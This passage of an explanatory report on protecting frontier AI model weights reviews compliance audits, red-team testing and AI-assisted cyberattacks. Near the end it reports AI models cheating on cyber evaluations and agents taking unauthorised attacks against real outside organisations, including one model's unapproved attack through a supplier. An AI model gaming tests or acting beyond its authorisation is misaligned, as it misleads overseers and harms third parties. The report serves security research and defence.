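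Many of these weaknesses came from failures to carry out controls. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 flaws from its previous assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution but had not applied it because of a contractor's error. In several other tests, the system logged the intruders' activity, but the operators did not read the logs. A careful assessor should have marked such controls as unmet.

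Other controls were in place, but the testers got past them. One system limited each user's access by role but sent its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it. Another system had software that correctly detected the intruders, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. An assessor who asked only whether the system had role-based access or intrusion detection would have marked both controls as met.

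The patching control, SI-2, requires both testing updates and installing them on time, and these duties can conflict. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install updates within 21 days, but that fully testing an update could take months because the system was so complex. Such a programme would have to rush the tests, miss the deadline or set a much longer one.

Many officials, including some whose systems had never been tested, believed their systems were secure because of the controls they had applied. GAO's review is strong evidence against relying on a list of applied controls alone. It is weaker evidence on whether meeting more of the required controls improves security, because GAO did not compare programmes that met most of them with programmes that met few. The systems were also still under development, so the programmes could still fix the flaws before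 putting the systems into service.

The tests probably understate what a state could do. Most lasted a few days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The testers generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and did not examine counterfeit parts. Some programme officials objected that the testers received more information than a real attacker would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency dismissed this because a real attacker would have more time and money to find the same information.

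### Flaws that survive full compliance

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) looked for weaknesses that would remain even if an organisation followed a standard exactly. Six researchers examined three sets of rules line by line: the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting tax information, the payment card industry's security standard, and one of the standards for North American electricity systems. They found 148 problems, then asked four compliance experts to judge 49 of them.

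| Standard | Controls | Problems found | High or extremely high risk | Experts confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information | 309 | 81 | 15 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electricity | 79 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The tax rules are the most relevant to federal catalogs because their technical section, which contains 40 of the 81 problems, is copied from older versions of SP 800-53. NIST has since revised the catalog, partly to remove ambiguity and clarify who is responsible for what, so the current edition may not have the same flaws.

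Some of the problems were omissions. The tax rules included steps for restoring a system from backups after an attack, but did not require technicians to check whether the attacker had tampered with the backups. The electricity standard required 90 days of logs, although a skilled intruder can stay in a network for years. If Microsoft's key left the company in 2021, logs from that time would have been deleted under a 90-day rule long before anyone noticed the forged tokens in 2023.

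Other rules gave organisations a reason to do less. The card standard set extra checks for firms that used wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so a firm could avoid those checks by not using the tools. Stevens and colleagues rated this a low risk. Vague wording, such as requirements that applied only "when feasible", was more common.

Auditors certified in September 2013 that the retailer Target met the card standard, and that November it suffered a massive data breach. The attackers first got in through a refrigeration and heating contractor. According to GAO, reports indicate that they could then reach the payment system because it shared a network with another system.

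Stevens and colleagues found a related gap in the 2016 version of the payment card standard, which covered only the part of the network that held card data. A firm could pass an audit with no security on neighbouring systems. The standard's publisher changed this rule in the next version after receiving the researchers' findings. A rating that covered only an AI lab's training cluster would have a similar gap.

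The experts' answers support the researchers' main claim. The experts confirmed 73 percent of the 49 problems, but that figure is a poor estimate for all 148 because the researchers gave priority to the most serious problems when choosing the 49. An expert could also confirm a problem after seeing it in practice, even if no attacker had ever used it. For the electricity standard, the expert confirmed only one of nine problems, partly because related standards covered some of the gaps.

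Compliant organisations may also do more than the rules require. Two of the experts worked for New York City's cyber defence agency, where a board had to approve new software and an automatic system raised an alarm when anyone connected an unfamiliar device. These measures reduced several of the risks that the tax rules left open. The study is therefore most relevant to an organisation that does only what the rules require. All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists.

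### Approval without confidence

More recent reporting raises doubts about whether federal approval means that reviewers were satisfied with a system's controls. *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into Government Community Cloud High, a group of Microsoft services for sensitive government information. In the investigation, reviewers said that Microsoft had failed for years to explain fully how it protected data moving between its servers.

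An internal government report from late 2024 said that poor documentation left the reviewers with a "lack of confidence" in judging the system's overall security, as quoted in beSpacific's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*. FedRAMP approved the system anyway, with what ProPublica describes as a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies. *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* (carleysalmon, 2024), a Microsoft blog post updated in April 2025, dates the approval to 26 December 2024.

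The controls may have worked well despite the poor documents, but the reviewers could not tell. An analyst who treated the approval as proof of every required control would therefore be claiming more than the reviewers did.

ProPublica has also reported that Microsoft used staff in China and elsewhere to maintain cloud systems for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. FedRAMP had approved that cloud for moderate-impact information. Cybersecurity experts warned that such arrangements could expose the government to spying. ProPublica reported no known theft, but the risk matters to any lab that rents its computers and relies on the provider to screen the people who run them.

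### Evidence that controls help

Some of the same cases also provide the best evidence for controls. The State Department discovered the 2023 email theft because its security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched a log of mailbox activity for anything unusual. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the new alerts could have reflected normal activity, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

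The department had the log only because it paid for a premium licence. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers include such logs at no extra charge. Once Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, the hackers almost immediately tried to get back in by phishing, or tricking users into giving them access. Microsoft took this as a sign that it had blocked their original way in.

Monitoring detected a capable state group, but only after the group had taken thousands of emails. Detection at that stage would come too late to protect a lab's weights.

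In one of the weapon tests GAO describes, the system also kept out remote attackers satisfactorily, but not insiders or people who could get physically close to it. This fits RAND's view that a lab needs separate measures against remote, insider and physical attacks.

In 2017, attackers broke into Equifax, a credit reporting company, through a flaw in common web software and reached the personal data of more than 145 million people. A patch had been available since March, but Equifax had not installed it by the time of the attack in mid-May. Patching is a basic control, and meeting any deadline of a month or less would have closed that route.

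| Case | Missing from the requirements | Not carried out | In place but beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | A record of issued tokens | Retirement of the 2016 key | Separation of consumer and business accounts |
| Weapon systems, 2012–2017 | Not assessed | Repair of known flaws, review of logs | Role-based access, intrusion detection |
| Equifax, 2017 | None identified | Installation of an available patch | None identified |

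The middle column supports using control lists. Attackers and testers often succeeded because an organisation had not done something that ordinary lists already require, and a good assessment could have found the gap first. The weaknesses in the other two columns are more worrying for a lab defending against a state, because the lab could have them and still pass a thorough assessment.

Larger comparisons are possible for ordinary cybercrime. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have a few basic technical controls, and insurers can compare claims from customers with and without a particular measure. These comparisons mainly cover common attacks, which fall in RAND's lower classes.

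Even a large difference in claims would be hard to interpret, because a firm that seeks a certificate may be more careful in other ways too. Insurers also learn mostly about attacks that cost their customers money, so a spy who copied a file without disrupting anything might never cause a claim.

### Why cases cannot settle the question

A list of famous breaches can make compliance look useless even when it works. Imagine 1,000 organisations, of which 900 meet a standard and 100 do not. Each year, attackers break into 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. Newspapers could then report 18 breaches at compliant organisations and only ten at the others, although compliance went with one-fifth of the risk. (These figures are invented.)

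A study based on reported breaches can also make organisations with good monitoring look less secure than those that miss intrusions. The State Department was the first victim to discover the 2023 intrusion, and most of the others learned of it only because Microsoft identified them. If nobody had detected the forged tokens, all 22 organisations would have counted as secure in such a study.

Victims' own accounts can also be wrong. In September 2023, Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the hackers had obtained its key. It soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of that explanation, but did not correct the post until March 2024. During those six months, anyone classifying the breach by type of failure could have blamed the wrong control.

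Researchers lack a comparison group for state operations. They would need to know how often states attacked organisations with many controls and similar organisations with few, including failed attempts, but states keep their operations secret and defenders rarely publish the attacks they stop. An organisation with valuable secrets is also likely to have more controls and to attract more attacks, so a simple comparison could suggest that controls cause breaches.

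There are also too few frontier labs for statistics to help much. Suppose five labs met every control on a list and none had its model weights stolen in a year. If each lab had faced a 45 percent chance of theft, independently of the others, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of no thefts at all. A year without theft at all five labs would therefore be weak evidence that the risk at any one of them was low.

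## Testing a lab's defences against simulated state attackers

A lab can test its defences before a real theft by hiring a red team, a group that attacks an organisation as a real adversary would, and seeing how close the team gets to the model weights. The test gives direct evidence of how well the defences resist attack, whereas a completed control list shows only which controls the lab has put in place.

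### Tests in RAND's benchmarks

RAND included some form of testing in its 2024 benchmark for every security level.

| Level | Who tests | What the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The lab's own security team | A search for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation | A review and attempted break-in before the lab considers the system secure |
| SL3 | An elite outside team, alongside continuous testing by the lab | Substantial funding, access to the design and code, employee credentials, tests of physical security |
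| SL4 | An outside team that has dealt with capable foreign intelligence services | Attempts to move data out of the protected environment |
| SL5 | A dedicated team of top specialists | An active search for zero-days that might affect the system |

The biggest change comes at SL3, where the lab gives the red team the system's design and code, which a real intruder might spend months working out. The lab also provides employee credentials, so that the team can test what a dishonest employee could do. The team can ask for any other access that would let it test another part of the system. RAND wants team members as skilled as those of Google's Project Zero, a group that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software.

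In some SL4 tests, a team starts at the server that holds the weights and looks for a way to get information out. The lab also runs software in the protected environment that repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. If the software gets through, the isolation has failed. These tests check the last barrier even if nobody has broken in, and they make SC-7(10), NIST's enhancement on preventing exfiltration, more concrete.

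SL5 adds research into flaws, not a larger simulated attack. None of the benchmarks requires a lab to withstand a full simulation of an OC5 operation, the kind SL5 is meant to stop. RAND also doesn't say how much funding counts as substantial, how long the outside team should work or how many attacks it should make, so two labs could both claim to have passed the SL3 test after very different efforts.

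### Two older yardsticks

Other fields have graded resistance to attackers for decades. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards and firewalls, measures the effort that an attack requires. In version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation method, evaluators give each attack points for five factors and add them up:

**Attack potential = time + expertise + knowledge + access + equipment**

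| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson: 0 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Critical secrets: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several kinds of custom-built equipment: 9 |

A product earns the top rating for resistance if the evaluators find no workable attack that scores below 25 points for difficulty. The easiest successful attack therefore decides the rating, and a product gets no credit for having many defences if one easy method gets past them all. A plain count of controls would still give credit for each of those defences.

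Even the top rating does not cover some attacks that the most capable states could carry out. An attack that takes several kinds of expert four months, with public information and ordinary equipment, scores 21, and a top-rated product has to resist it. If the same experts need more than six months, the attack scores 27, and the product can keep its rating even if it fails to stop it. RAND's OC4 operation lasts a year and its OC5 operation several years, so both could include attacks of this second kind. The evaluators also usually assume that a product's administrators are trustworthy, which an AI lab worried about bribery cannot do.

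IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, has four main security levels, which are separate from RAND's. They range from level 1, for casual or accidental misuse, to level 4, for deliberate attacks by highly motivated people with sophisticated methods, extensive resources and specialist skills. The standards don't put numbers on those resources, so level 4 could describe a routine state operation or a top-priority one.

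Their most useful idea for AI labs is to distinguish a system's target, capability and achieved security levels. The owner sets the target after assessing the risks. The capability level is what the equipment can provide if engineers configure it properly, and the achieved level is what the installed system actually provides.

Google DeepMind's plan to use SL2 for certain models sets a target. A lab gains a capability when it buys chips that can keep weights encrypted during use, but if its engineers leave the decryption keys on an ordinary server, the security it achieves is much lower than the chips allow. A red team might find those keys, which an analyst who read only the lab's policy and purchase list would miss. However, IEC 62443 ties its levels to technical requirements, so an assessor may still judge the achieved level largely from a checklist.

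### What tests of British banks have found

British financial regulators have run realistic attacks on banks, insurers and other important firms since 2014 through a programme called CBEST, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic*. Threat intelligence specialists first work out which attackers and methods would be plausible and severe for a particular firm. A red team then imitates them against the firm's live systems. The European Central Bank has a similar framework, TIBER-EU, and EU rules for the largest financial firms require at least 12 weeks of active testing.

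The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 tests. The attackers that teams simulated most often included highly capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Common scenarios were a compromised supplier, deceived staff and an insider misusing their access.

Many of the weaknesses the teams exploited were basic. Some firms had unpatched or inconsistently configured systems, weak passwords, or passwords stored in ordinary spreadsheets and shared folders. Others gave administrators too much access or did not properly separate their development systems from those that ran the business. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Poorly tuned monitoring made it harder for firms to notice an attack early or detect data leaving the network.

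American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts this kind of test with traditional audits and notes that the gaps persist even at some of the world's most heavily regulated institutions. Regulated banks have plenty of written policies on passwords and patches, but the red teams found places where practice didn't follow them.

The regulators counted 469 successful tactics in the 13 tests, or about 36 per test. A tactic here is one step in an attack, such as getting in or moving to another machine, so the teams didn't necessarily reach their final goal 469 times. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many tactics the teams tried.

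Firms also rated their own use of threat intelligence, and on average their scores exceeded the targets in all four areas assessed. These scores are consistent with the test results, because a bank can study attackers well and still manage passwords badly. But an outsider who saw only the self-assessments would have had a more favourable view of the firms' security than the red teams did.

The findings are less informative about advanced attacks because, as in the American weapon-system tests, simple methods often worked and the teams had no need for sophisticated ones. If a bank fixed its passwords and patched its software, the next team would have to try something harder. Only that kind of test would show how well the bank withstood the methods that distinguish states from other attackers.

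CBEST also shows how to combine tests with control lists. The Bank of England links each technical finding to an entry in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, so a firm can look up guidance on the measure that failed. It also advises firms to check that a fix works and has reduced their exposure before closing the finding.

### How much a failed attack proves

If a red team steals the weights even once, the lab has a serious weakness. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the lab is secure, because the team may have been unlucky or missed a route that another team would have found.

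Suppose that independent teams attack a lab *n* times and always fail. At 95 percent confidence, the highest success rate compatible with that record is:

**Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Failed attacks | True success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

After ten failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 failed attacks, more than four times the number of tests that the regulators summarised for the British financial sector in 2025. Even at 5 percent, a state that made ten independent attempts would have a 40 percent chance of at least one success.

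These calculations also assume that the attacks are independent and that the lab stays the same. Ten attempts by one team using its usual methods would reveal less than ten attempts by different teams. If the lab rebuilds its training cluster after the fifth test, the earlier results may no longer apply.

Supporters of testing reasonably reply that a red team doesn't give up after its first idea fails, so one long test can contain dozens of failed attempts by different routes. The team can also report how far it got, which is more informative than whether it stole the weights.

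Testing the stages separately also helps. If an attacker has to get through three barriers, and ten attacks on each have failed, the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success is 26 percent for each barrier and 0.26 × 0.26 × 0.26, or about 1.8 percent, for all three. The combined limit holds only if the barriers fail independently, and the confidence in it is lower, around 86 percent. But the lab would learn more from 30 tests of single barriers than from 30 attempts at the whole theft, most of which might stop at the first barrier and leave the other two untested.

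### The gap between a red team and a state

A hired team is much smaller than the operations it is supposed to imitate. Ten people working for 12 weeks put in about 2.3 person-years. RAND's OC4 operation, with 100 people for a year, has 43 times as much labour. An OC5 operation, with 1,000 people for three years, has 1,300 times as much, and its budget of up to $1 billion would be hard for any lab to match in a test.

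States can also draw on years of earlier work, while a red team usually has to start with what its members know and can buy. RAND cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011 alone.

The law also bars a red team from threatening an employee's family or secretly tampering with a supplier's products. And the team has too little time for what RAND calls candidate placement, in which a state trains an agent who then gets a job at the target. RAND's experts thought this was infeasible for criminals but rated its feasibility 3 out of 5 for OC4 and 5 out of 5 for OC5.

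A lab can get around part of this problem by giving the testing team access that a state would have to work for. A foreign agent might need years to rise through the company, so the lab can give a tester that agent's job title and access for a month. It can also assume that a supplier's software is hostile and let the team control it. The team then tests the remaining defences at a small fraction of the cost of the whole operation. RAND's SL3 tests already use this approach by giving the team credentials and code.

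Some defences are also easier to test because they don't depend on how the attacker works. If hardware caps the data leaving a building, engineers can measure the flow under the heaviest load they can create, without knowing which secret technique a state would use to reach the weights. They do still have to find every connection out of the building.

A team cannot try a method that none of its members has thought of, however much help it gets. A team of former intelligence officers might know some of states' secret methods but could not lawfully use them. So when a team simulating one of the most capable states fails to break in, the result is mainly evidence about the lab's defences against known kinds of attack.

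Someone also has to decide which class of attacker a test represents, such as whether a team of 15 former intelligence officers with full design access is closer to OC3 or OC4. RAND's classes and feasibility scores rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about state attackers. On attacks specific to AI systems, most agreed only that the uncertainty was large. An attacker-based rating can therefore look more exact than the knowledge behind it, just as a coverage figure of 95 percent can.

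A lab could reduce this problem by publishing, along with the level, the team's size, budget, time and access, and how far it got. Readers who disagreed about the class could then draw their own conclusions. If ten people with $500,000 and an ordinary employee's login took the weights in two months, the lab would clearly fall short of SL3, since RAND allows an OC3 operation up to $1 million and several months. If they failed, the lab would have passed a demanding test, but a single result is limited statistical evidence.

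### AI and the size of an attack

RAND defined its attacker classes in 2024 partly by the number of people in an operation and their skills. AI models can now do some of the operation's work, so a team of the same size and skill may be able to do more.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests how well AI models can attack networks without human help by using simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

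In results from May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the corporate network in six of ten attempts and the industrial system, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate network in three of ten attempts.

Small samples are a problem here too. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But even a low rate matters if an attacker can easily try again. An attacker with a 30 percent chance each time would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, provided nobody noticed the failures.

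The simulated networks are small, and the model starts with access to them. In July 2026, AISI noted that its simulated networks lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alert. A frontier lab should have all three. AISI also reported that month that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a good score may partly reflect shortcuts.

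The results are therefore no evidence that one person with an AI model can carry out an OC4 operation. An OC2 attacker, a capable individual with several weeks to spare, could easily do twenty hours of skilled work. The clearest change is at the bottom of the scale. RAND's OC1 attacker, who has limited expertise and a few days, would have struggled to attack a corporate network in 2024. With a model that can do the technical work, such a person might now perform parts of an attack that used to require a professional.

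AI's effect on stronger attackers is harder to estimate. A criminal group of ten might do technical work that once took a much larger team, but AI offers less help with an armed break-in or an in-person bribe. States can use the same models and have more computers to run them on. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested seven models on AISI's two ranges and found that each tenfold increase in computing power improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore buy some extra capability without recruiting anyone, which makes headcount a worse guide to the threat than it was in 2024.

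Less wealthy attackers may soon have similar tools. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule. In his essay for the think tank IFP, Nevo also expects AI to give attackers with fewer resources increasing power.

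RAND described its feasibility scores as estimates for the time of writing and marked the attacks that it expected to change very rapidly. If an attack's score for OC2 rises from 1 to 2, RAND's rule moves the measures against that attack from SL3 to SL2. A lab could then drop below SL2 without changing anything, because SL2 would require more than before.

Defenders benefit from the same models. In July 2026, AISI reported that its engineers had used several of them to look for weaknesses in its research platform. One model found a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. AISI thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Usage charges were under £150 for finding this attack and under £1,000 for the whole project. At that price, a lab could search for weaknesses after every major change to its systems, although it would still need people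 to check the findings and repair the flaws.

AI agents used to test a lab's defences could also attack outside targets. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, it published an investigation into why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted an unapproved attack through a supplier. A lab that used such agents to test its defences would need to keep them away from outside systems.

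A lab that passed an SL3 test in January 2026 faced a red team that didn't have Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. Criminals may soon have open models that are just as capable, so the lab would have to repeat the test with similarly capable tools to find out whether it would still pass.
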